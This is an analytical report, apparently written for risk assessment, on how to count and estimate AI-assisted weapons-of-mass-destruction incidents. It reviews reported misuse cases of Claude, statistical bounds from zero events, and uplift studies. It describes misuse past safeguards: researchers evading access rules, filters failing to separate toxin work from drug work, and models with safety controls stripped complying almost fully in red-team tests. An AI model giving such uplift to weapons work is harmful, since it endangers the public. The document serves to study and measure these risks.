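The company could see what its users typed, what its model Claude replied, and some account details, but not what happened in the laboratories. In the avian influenza case, its investigators inferred from descriptions of genetic data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. In the chikungunya case, they inferred from later write-ups that the work had gone beyond a proposal. These inferences are reasonable, but nobody outside the company has been able to check them.

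Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions, techniques and most of the exact agents, though it named the chikungunya virus. It explained that the people involved are working scientists whom publicity could harm, and added, "We do not assert that they intended harm." All five cases involved people who broke the company's rules on which countries may use its models. These violations are well enough supported to code, but they concern access and don't establish what the research was for.

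The AI's role varied a great deal among the five cases. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's automated filter blocked every exchange connected with the original grant application, which was for gain-of-function research. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, in this case transmissibility and the ability to evade immunity. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. That saved a lot of time on scientific writing, but whether it is uplift towards a weapon depends on the answer to the second question, which is unknown.

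The filter largely didn't interfere with the two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from getting information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these were trained researchers working on new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably distinguish work on medicines from work on poisons, because it can't infer intent from technical questions. An outside coder who sees only a summary of the conversations has the same difficulty, with less information to judge from.

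Anthropic draws a narrower conclusion from the cases than much of the coverage does. It treats them as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern use its models for significant dual-use work despite its rules, often knowing that the work is dual use. It does not take them to show that Claude is now bringing a biological threat closer.

Press coverage dropped some of this caution. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which the company did not assert. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* did much the same. Even a careful account can get a detail backwards. In a list of the five cases, the physician and journalist Céline Gounder described the orthopoxvirus proposal as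 a plan to make the viruses better at evading immune defences. According to Anthropic, the researchers proposed to delete a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus. The company points out that the knowledge might serve either purpose, but a coder who relied on Gounder's account would record the wrong experiment.

### Weapons developers or ordinary virologists

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Dustin Volz of The New York Times quotes him as calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. If he is right, the second question is answered and there are as many as five AI cases.

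Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagrees. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), he says nobody can determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement isn't proof either, since the US military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops. To decide, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publication records, their institutions and funding, and separate evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

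A suspicious feature should raise the odds of weapons development only if it is more likely in weapons work than in legitimate research. Breaking Anthropic's access rules barely distinguishes the two, because Anthropic bars whole countries and a vaccine researcher in one of them would have to break the same rules as a weapons developer. Koblentz allows that the rule-breaking might reflect a wish for secrecy, or just a scientist's wish for the best available tool. An expert in AI and biosecurity who spoke to Gounder anonymously also found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European counterparts.

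A link to a military institute carries somewhat more weight, because a weapons programme would probably have one and most civilian projects would not. The most suggestive detail in the toxin case is that the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in progress reports. Vague reports aren't needed to get access to a model. Someone in a weapons programme might well want them, but so might a scientist guarding unpublished results.

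Weber may be starting from a different estimate of the background risk. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and someone confident of this will need less evidence from each case. But Anthropic did not say that the five researchers came from those countries, and if Weber saw only the report, he knew no more about their institutions than other readers did. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic and had access to the details, called military gain-of-function research concerning and said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise it.

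Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of people who worked in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Scientists can therefore be sincere about their work when the programme's leaders are not, so the coder has to ask about the intentions of both the user and whoever directs the work. Anthropic also argues that openly malicious actors are often unsophisticated, while capable ones make their work look beneficial. This is plausible, but it can't serve as a coding rule, because if looking innocent counted as a sign of sophistication, no evidence could clear anyone.

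Koblentz's position fits the public evidence better. The right entry for intent in all five rows is "unknown" rather than "no". Governments that received the company's private findings may be able to give a firmer answer.

### Clear use of AI, conventional weapons

There is little doubt about intent in the Yemen case. Anthropic describes a cell with programmes for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to write the code that steers and stabilises a missile in flight. It test-fired a rocket and came back to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz infers from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

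This is far stronger evidence of practical help than anything in the biological cases. Still, the members already had expertise and hardware, and by the time Anthropic banned them they had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude. The company has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It classifies the case under conventional weapons and reports no chemical, biological or nuclear payload. A long-range missile could carry one, so an analyst who counts delivery systems might include the case. Outsiders may also eventually be able to verify it, unlike a case that rests on a grant application, because governments and United Nations panels have often reconstructed missile programmes from recovered parts.

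By contrast, the Cambridge study of Boko Haram, which Antonia Juelich published in July 2026, has testimony but no logs. Juelich held her interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Her 27 interviewees came from both factions of the movement. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), which also reports that leaders set up dedicated teams and restricted who could use the tools. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes a mundane use, in which fighters asked how to jump defensive trenches.

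Former members can describe motives and habits that no company could see in its logs. They can also misremember, exaggerate or tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. In the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she has worked on the case for almost a decade and it still requires a lot of trust building. Trust makes frank answers more likely, but it doesn't replace chat logs. It is also unclear what the fighters could have done without AI, since eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* mentions the internet and foreign and local expertise as other sources of knowledge. One former fighter did give a reason to prefer AI: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

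The most relevant finding for WMD, from HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, is that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI had stayed conventional. A coder should record the openness as a statement of attitude. It should not be combined with the use of AI for explosives and counted as an AI-WMD case, because nobody reported using AI to pursue mass-casualty weapons.

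The two American bombings are simpler. Police described the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a Palm Springs fertility clinic that May had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The fact that the bombers consulted chatbots doesn't show that either man needed one.

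Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as WMD, partly because incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail. That is a good argument for recording these attacks, even though researchers can learn as little about pathogens or nerve agents from them as from the Boko Haram study. The attacks also provide evidence for testing claims about AI and terrorism, many of which, CSIS warns, have been shaped more by speculation than by demonstrated use.

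### A WMD plot with no documented AI

The Gujarat plot is the only entry in which investigators allege a plan to attack people with one of these weapons. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged a doctor and two other men with planning to poison people in public places for the Islamic State. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) and ThePrint both describe foreign handlers who guided the accused, but neither documents any role for AI.

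This agency's charges over the car bombing that killed 11 people refer to ChatGPT, so its investigators sometimes examine chat histories and report what they find. The absence of any mention of AI in the ricin case is therefore slight evidence that the men didn't use it. But the investigators may have had no reason to mention AI, or no access to the right accounts. The best entry is "none documented", which should change if a trial produces more evidence. Even if the men did use a chatbot, its uplift would be as doubtful as in the Cologne ricin case, because they also had helpers abroad.

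### From none to six

The same ten entries produce very different totals, depending on what a coder requires.

| What the coder requires | Entries that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A WMD attack or attempt that would not have happened without AI | None | 0 |
| Established intent to make a WMD, and documented AI help | None | 0 |
| AI help with research that could serve a biological weapon, for a military institute | Chikungunya | 1 |
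| The same kind of research with any reported link to a state | Chikungunya, orthopoxviruses, venom peptides, toxin redesign | 4 |
| The same kind of research, whoever did it | All five biological cases | 5 |
| The same, plus missiles that could in principle deliver a WMD | The five and Yemen | 6 |

Adding Boko Haram and the two bombings would bring the total to nine, but the only thing connecting those three with WMD is that the people involved were violent. The Gujarat plot never qualifies because it did not involve AI.

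The total in the second row is the most disputed. It is zero on Koblentz's reading and could be five on Weber's, even though nothing more would be known about Claude's part in the work. A headline total of five would therefore mostly reflect a judgement about the aims of unnamed scientists. START's rules on state direction and violence would exclude all five whether Koblentz or Weber is right.

An analyst who needs one number for the risk of attacks should use the strict definition, because the looser ones include incidents that may have no bearing on attacks. Someone designing safeguards has good reason to look at all six. Both should state the definition in the same sentence as the total.

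### Why no rate follows

Five cases in a report covering about eight months can't be converted into a rate of seven or eight a year. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel examples it had found, and that they aren't typical misuse. In the biological section it set out to describe people whose work looked legitimate, so the lack of an obvious would-be terrorist among the five reflects that choice. Readers can't infer from it whether any such person was using Claude.

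How the company finds cases also affects what kinds of cases it finds. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on location. A researcher doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules, and the company might never have noticed them. This could make dual-use research with AI seem more concentrated in hostile states than it is. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that in each of the five cases the company suspected a link to the government or military of a banned country, deliberate concealment, or both. That pattern partly reflects how the company found the cases.

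The report's closest thing to a denominator is a 30-day sweep of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder points out that the company didn't say how many were in the worrying group, so nobody outside the company can calculate their share. The count also can't be multiplied by twelve to get a yearly total, because research projects last for months and many would appear again in the next sweep. The sweep is most useful for showing that a link to such an institution is not strong evidence of a weapon, since most of the linked work was ordinary science.

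A developer also sees only its own platform. In the chikungunya case, some of the work went to a competitor's model, and Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model or whether it produced an answer. Part of the answer to the third question, what the AI did, may therefore be in another company's records. Boko Haram's members named products from six developers, each of which could have seen at most part of what the group was doing.

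Anthropic has published much more about hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observations to a standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. A sample of that size allows comparisons that five stories don't, such as that 560 accounts used AI to help write malicious software, but only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

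Even so, the dataset doesn't measure the rate of AI-assisted hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says the company selected the 832 accounts from those banned that year because it had enough detail on them. They may well be busier and more dangerous than the rest. The share rose from 33% to 56% within this selected group, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They think attackers' behaviour changed too, since more of the later accounts sought help with live operations.

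Their scoring method, which is also relevant to biological cases, adds scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk equations multiply the factors, so a case with no clear intent scores zero however much the model helped. With addition, that case can still receive a high enough score to be noticed, which suits a security team deciding what to look at next. However, they acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. All five biological cases might score fairly high while their chance of leading to an attack remained unknown. For estimating risk, it is better to leave the six answers separate.

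Public databases of AI incidents have looser entry rules than a WMD analyst would want. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, accepts alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated, and a chatbot can be implicated without having made any difference. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a monitor based on news stories, distinguishes incidents, where AI has led directly or indirectly to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The Las Vegas bombing might be an incident under these definitions, while the five biological cases would be hazards at most. The distinction is helpful, but it doesn't test whether the outcome would have been the same without AI, and a collection built from news stories will repeat their mistakes.

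Developers other than Anthropic have published little about biological misuse. OpenAI and Google publish accounts of misuse, but these mainly cover hacking, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, every case on a list compiled today would involve Claude users. Because reporting is not mandatory, as some people propose it should be, the list would depend on which companies chose to publish and could not show whose models people misuse most.

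## What can be calculated from no events or very few

Under the strictest definition, there have been no AI cases. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on how frequent WMD attacks that depend on AI can be. This limit is easy to calculate but very loose.

### The rule of three

Suppose that attacks happen independently at a steady average rate of r per year. The probability of seeing none in n years is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in that time. The highest rate they don't reject is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives rn = 2.996, so after n years with no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

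Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. If 100 patients have had an operation and none has died, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%. They restrict the rule to groups of more than 30 patients. With fewer, it overstates the upper bound on the probability. When n is a number of years, 3/n is a yearly rate, which can be greater than one, so an analyst has to convert it into a probability.

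The public has had capable chatbots for about four years. That puts the upper bound at 3/4, or 0.75 attacks a year, which implies a 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%, chance of at least one attack in a given year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so the bound rules out almost no one's estimate. Lowering it to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

A longer record with no events gives a tighter bound. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic in the 35 years that START's database covers, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/35, or about 0.09 a year. But nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT, so applying this bound to the present assumes that AI has not changed the rate.

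Using the bound as a best guess is also a mistake, since zero events in four years is just as compatible with a rate of one event in a million years. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the bound's pessimism compounds when people combine several such probabilities. An analyst who multiplies the upper bounds for each stage of an attack will get a figure far more pessimistic than the 95% label implies.

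### Attacks that nobody detects

The rule assumes that every attack would become known. If only a fraction d would, the absence of known attacks limits the rate of detected attacks, r × d, so the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(dn). If half would become known, the four-year bound doubles to 1.5 attacks a year, or a 78% chance of at least one attack in a year. If one in ten would, the bound is 7.5 a year.

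The chance of detection, d, may be well below one even for a mass poisoning or an epidemic, because investigators have to recognise the event as an attack and find out that the attacker depended on AI. Nobody knows d for secret state programmes, so no bound can be calculated for them.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in, and updates it with the data. For event rates, statisticians often use a gamma distribution as the prior. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, have the same effect as having already seen *a* events in *b* years. After *k* events in another *n* years, the estimated rate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *n*).

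The table applies two gamma priors to the same four quiet years.

| | Prior worth one event in 1 year | Prior worth one event in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate before the data | 1 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Estimated rate after four quiet years | 0.2 a year | 0.0096 a year |
| Chance of an attack in the next year | 17% | 0.95% |
| 95% upper bound on the rate | 0.6 a year | 0.029 a year |

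The two estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, and little of that difference comes from the data. The years without an event cut the higher estimate by 80%, because they would be unlikely at a rate of one event a year, but they cut the lower estimate by only 4%.

The higher prior seems neutral because it treats every yearly probability between 0 and 100% as equally likely. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by a group of scientific advisers for the US Defense Department, gives the equivalent formula for drawing balls from an urn. After N white balls and no others, the chance that the next is white is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same formula, after four years without an attack, the chance that the next year also has none is 5/6, which leaves a 17% chance of an attack. Few specialists would accept that figure, because they know something about how hard such attacks are. The prior has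 to come from that knowledge or from the record before AI, though using the record requires a difficult choice of reference class. Anyone reading a Bayesian estimate based on zero events should look at the prior first, because it largely determines the result.

### What a quiet year is worth

Much of the debate is about probabilities far smaller than 53% or 17%. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses a model built partly on expert judgement to estimate the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI help and 1.05% with it. Suppose an analyst wants to know which figure describes the present, and can only observe whether such an epidemic happens each year.

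A year without an attack has a probability of 99.85% if the lower figure is right and 98.95% if the higher one is. By Bayes' rule, each such year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.009. Four such years multiply the odds by 1.037, so an analyst who started at 50–50 would now give the lower figure a probability of 50.9%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 255 years (ln 10 / ln 1.0091), or about 510 if only half of such attacks would be recognised as attacks.

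A hypothesis that the risk is 50% a year is much easier to test. A quiet year is about twice as likely if the risk is 0.15% as if it is 50%, so four quiet years shift the odds against the 50% hypothesis by a factor of 16. The analyst who started at 50–50 would now give it a probability of about 6%. The quiet years since ChatGPT are decent evidence against the most alarming forecasts, though they provide almost no evidence about whether AI has multiplied a small risk by seven.

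An attack is seven times as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one, so a single attack would offset the evidence from about 215 quiet years. But even if the higher figure is right, there is a 90% chance that the next ten years will pass without an attack. A government that waits for enough evidence to tell which figure is right will probably wait for decades, and that evidence may be an epidemic.

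### Learning from smaller attacks

Frequent events are more informative. START's list averages about eight attacks and attempts a year across all types of CBRN weapon. A year with exactly eight would be about 12 times as likely at that rate as it would be if AI had doubled the rate to 16. (Attacks come in clusters, so the true ratio is lower.) But the number of these mostly small attacks is evidence about the risk of a catastrophe only if the two are related.

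JASON explains that seismologists can't predict a particular earthquake, but they can use the many small ones to estimate how often a large one should occur, because earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did the same for terrorism. They asked how likely it had been that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill as many people as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which they put at 2,749 deaths.

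Of the 13,274 deadly attacks in the data, 994 killed at least ten people. The death tolls of those 994 roughly follow a power law, in which the probability that one of them kills at least x people is (x/10)^(−1.4). An attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. The probability that an attack kills at least 2,749 people is about one in 2,600. Multiplying this by 994 gives an expected 0.38 attacks of that size, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

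Clauset and Woodard then allowed for uncertainty about the curve. They removed the New York attack from the data, drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to each. With a power law, they estimated the chance of an attack as large as New York's at 30%, or 35% when they also fitted where the tail began. Two other curves, which fitted the data about equally well, gave 19% and 11%. They concluded that an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. The largest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people, so all of these figures are extrapolations to an attack more than five times as large.

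For chemical and biological weapons alone, they estimated 2.3% over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.06% a year. They urge strong caution about reading the estimate as a forecast, because it assumes that terrorists will keep choosing weapons as they did in the past. One fear about AI is that it could change those choices.

They did make a forecast for all weapons together. The table shows the chance of at least one attack in 2012–2021 on the scale of the one on New York.

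| Curve fitted to attack sizes | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

JASON had made a similar calculation and got 7% for a decade. It used almost the same power law but assumed about 240 attacks a year, the average since 1968, whereas Clauset and Woodard's middle column uses the 2007 level. With 2,000 attacks a year, JASON's formula gives 43%. The choice of years to average therefore changed the answer about sixfold. A decade without such an attack could hardly have settled which answer was right, since it favours a 4% forecast over a 46% one by less than two to one.

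### The statisticians' replies

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the article with six replies, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several criticize how the curve models the largest events, which matter most.

For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of a catastrophe on that scale. Mohler (2013) found that their curve fits the mid-sized attacks well but not the 40 to 50 deadliest. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths, leaving 43 attacks above the bend, the estimate fell to about 4%. He had picked the bend by eye, and the statistical evidence for it was modest. He also says that 40 to 50 attacks may be too few to estimate the tail. If 43 attacks are too few to distinguish a 4% chance from a 37% chance, there are also too few serious biological attacks to do so, since that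 list is much shorter.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the error margins on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They applied the method 1,000 times in each of six set-ups and counted how often its 90% interval contained that answer. It did so about 90% of the time in four set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. A published interval can therefore be too narrow even when every calculation is correct.

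Clauset and Woodard replied in a *Rejoinder* (2013) that the power law is the only one of these curves with a published explanation of why large attacks should follow it. They say that without such an explanation, there is little theoretical reason to prefer one curve over another. There is no comparable explanation for attacks that involve AI, and there are no data to fit a curve to.

### Rates that change

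All the calculations so far assume a steady rate. White (2013) uses assassinations of American presidents to show how badly that assumption can fail. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 relying on those 40 years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

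The rate of terrorism also changes over time. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gill (2013) objects to treating 40 years of terrorism as draws from one distribution, because they cover several distinct eras. Mohler showed that a model can let the rate drift, and forecast that 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths would probably occur in 2012–2021. He could estimate the drift because he had a long series of such attacks, but nobody can estimate it for a type of attack that has never occurred.

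With AI, the rate of attacks could change quickly as developers release stronger models and add or remove safeguards. Four years without an attack then limit only the sum of the four yearly rates, to about 3. If the rate doubled every year, the yearly rates would be r, 2r, 4r and 8r, which add up to 15r. So r could be up to 0.2 and the latest year's rate up to 1.6, which is more than twice the bound for a steady rate. The bound for the coming year would be 3.2. An analyst who counts only experience with a model released six months ago gets an upper bound of 3/0.5, or six attacks a year. Better safeguards could equally have lowered the rate, and the absence of attacks doesn't show whether it rose or fell.

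### Attackers who adapt

Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, respond to defences. JASON gives the roadside bombs in Iraq as an example of a threat that evolved to counter security measures. A quiet period may mean that attackers are looking for a way round a safeguard, in which case the rate will jump when they find one. Mohler notes that attacks also set off further attacks within weeks or months. After one successful use of AI, others might copy it, and the next attack would no longer be independent of the last.

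Defences also affect what we can infer from the absence of attacks. Clauset and Woodard say that their probabilities hold only given the prevention efforts of the time, because their data contain only attacks that happened. Similarly, company filters, police work and controls on materials were in place during the four years without an AI-dependent attack, so those years are not evidence that removing any of these defences would be safe.

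### Harm from events larger than any on record

A decision about safeguards depends on expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size. When sizes follow a power law, a large share of that harm comes from events that haven't happened yet. Under Clauset and Woodard's main curve, attacks with more than 500 deaths would cause about 21% of all expected deaths from attacks that kill ten or more. About 15% of their resamples gave a slightly flatter curve, for which the share is 46%. For international attacks before 1998, the curve is so flat that the average is infinite. The number of people alive limits how many an attack can kill, but the average then depends on the limit the analyst chooses. Raising that limit from a million deaths to a billion roughly doubles the average, although no terrorist attack has ever killed a million people.

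Past deaths are therefore a poor guide to expected deaths. START's record averages about 16 deaths a year from CBRN attacks by non-state actors. That is less than 1% of Righetti's lower estimate, which corresponds to about 2,000 expected deaths a year, all from a kind of epidemic that nobody has yet caused.

Extrapolation can also overestimate the risk. Mohler calculated that under the main curve there is a 1% chance that the deadliest attack in a sample of this size kills 37,000 people or more, and asked whether a knife or a gun could do that. If not, the curve is wrong for those weapons. JASON worries about the opposite error, because an attack with a nuclear weapon would belong to a class with no past examples and could be more likely than a curve fitted to bombs and guns implies. An engineered pandemic would raise the same problem. In both cases, the missing information is what a weapon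 can physically do and who could make it, which can't be learned by counting past attacks.

### JASON's verdict

The Pentagon asked JASON whether scientific models could anticipate WMD terrorism. JASON found no credible documented method for doing so. It argued that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". The Cato Institute cited this in a response as support for an earlier argument that data mining won't discover terrorist plots in advance. The report does support that argument, but JASON distinguished finding a particular plot from estimating a probability over a decade, and it attempted such an estimate itself.

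Some social scientists had told JASON that their field should aim to understand possibilities and rough odds rather than to predict reliably. JASON replied that many scientific models give only probabilities and that scientists still test them. That is right for weather forecasts, which can be checked against thousands of days. Checking a claim of 1% a year would take centuries, so strictly requiring such tests would rule out any estimate of the risks discussed here. Officials would still have to decide about safeguards, and would do so using estimates they hadn't written down. A written estimate at least lets critics find the assumption that matters, as Clauset and Woodard did with JASON's figures. They found a small error in one constant and recalculated JASON's 23% for the decades up to 2006 as 18%, using 13,274 deadly attacks where JASON had used 9,101. They then showed that JASON's curve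 predicted too few attacks with ten or more deaths, and that correcting for this raised the figure to 32%.

JASON's more useful advice was to break the problem into smaller pieces that people can test. For example, researchers can give some beginners an AI model and others only a search engine, set them all the same harmless laboratory task, and count how many finish it. Nobody can wait 255 years to see whether AI raises the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.05%.

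## Replacing missing cases with tests and laboratory trials

Researchers have run an experiment much like that one, with 153 beginners in a real laboratory, as well as many cheaper tests. These substitutes for missing cases differ mainly in how much of a real attack they leave out.

| Substitute | What it measures | What the assessor still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Whether a model answers hard questions correctly | That a user would ask the right questions and could act on the answers |
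| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker | What a system produces for someone who knows what to ask for | That the output works and wasn't available elsewhere |
| Planning study | How experts rate a team's written plan | That a better plan means a better chance of success |
| Novice trial on computer tasks | How much better beginners do on screen with a model | That they could do the work by hand |
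| Novice trial in a laboratory | How many beginners complete harmless procedures | That the same would hold for a dangerous agent, made in secret |

### Knowledge tests

The claim that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that o3 beat the experts on questions in their own specialties.

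The test is hard partly because each question comes with several statements, between four and ten in tests of this type, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones to get it right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 22% for experts, 5% for novices with only the internet, and 28% for novices with AI models. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024, so the novices without AI may have done little better than guessing. Those with AI outscored the experts but still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. The comparison may also overstate their advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

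Two published VCT scores may be based on different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score for only the text questions, which excludes the 172 that need images and leaves 107. It warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. It also explains that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

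A high score on the VCT shows that the model has the knowledge, but a beginner may be unable to access it. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner wouldn't know to ask them or notice when an answer was wrong. A trained biologist could do both, so the score is probably a better guide to how much the model could help a biologist than to how much it could help a beginner.

### Experts in the attacker's role

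In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, which DW describes as an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, tested 27 leading models with simple, single questions that a terrorist might ask. Its press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, reports that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request.

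The organisation calls this help "uplift", but rating the answers doesn't show whether a search engine would have been just as useful. The test covers terrorism in general, so the one-third figure isn't specific to WMD. It could also be too low for a determined user, who would ask follow-up questions. Comparing models with and without safety controls is more informative, because it suggests that the controls account for many of the refusals.

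The 2022 experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which produced the 40,000 toxic molecules, tested a different kind of system, used by people who knew it well. The researchers changed software that normally penalises toxicity so that it rewarded it instead. One of them, Urbina, told Chemistry World that he left the search running overnight. Several of the molecules it produced closely resembled the nerve agent VX.

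The software also generated VX and other known chemical weapons, although none of them had been in its training data. This is the best evidence in the experiment, because it shows that the software's toxicity predictions were correct in at least some cases. The predictions for the new molecules had no such check, since nobody made the molecules or worked out whether anyone could. These predictions are also less reliable because the toxicity model was trained mainly on pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the new molecules were unlike any of these.

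The Japan Times (2022) objected that a list of molecules is not a weapon, because a computer "merely churns out ideas" and someone still has to make and test the molecules. It cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that those steps would be worth the trouble for anyone with bad intentions. That argument still holds. The newspaper was also reassured that computers had not proved good at inventing new drugs, but it was judging the software of 2022, and this may no longer be true.

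### Planning studies

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, tested whether chatbots helped teams plan a biological attack. They used models from the summer of 2023. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 15 three-person teams each planned for one of four scenarios. All the teams had internet access. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. The researchers did not name either chatbot.

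Experts then rated the plans on a nine-point scale, and the differences between teams with and without a chatbot were not statistically significant. For one chatbot, the difference was 0.56 points, with a p-value of 0.25. If the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

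According to Walsh, RAND concluded that such models don't make a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups any more likely. Four teams per chatbot are too few to support such a strong claim. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that planning an attack may be so difficult that every plan was bound to have serious flaws. In that case, a chatbot could correct several mistakes and the experts would still call the plan unworkable.

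Later planning studies have moved in the opposite direction from the RAND result. OpenAI ran a larger study in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students, and found small gains from GPT-4 that were not statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of newer models in which biologists with PhDs scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable. The trial had only 33 participants and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is a good reason not to cite the RAND study as evidence about current models.

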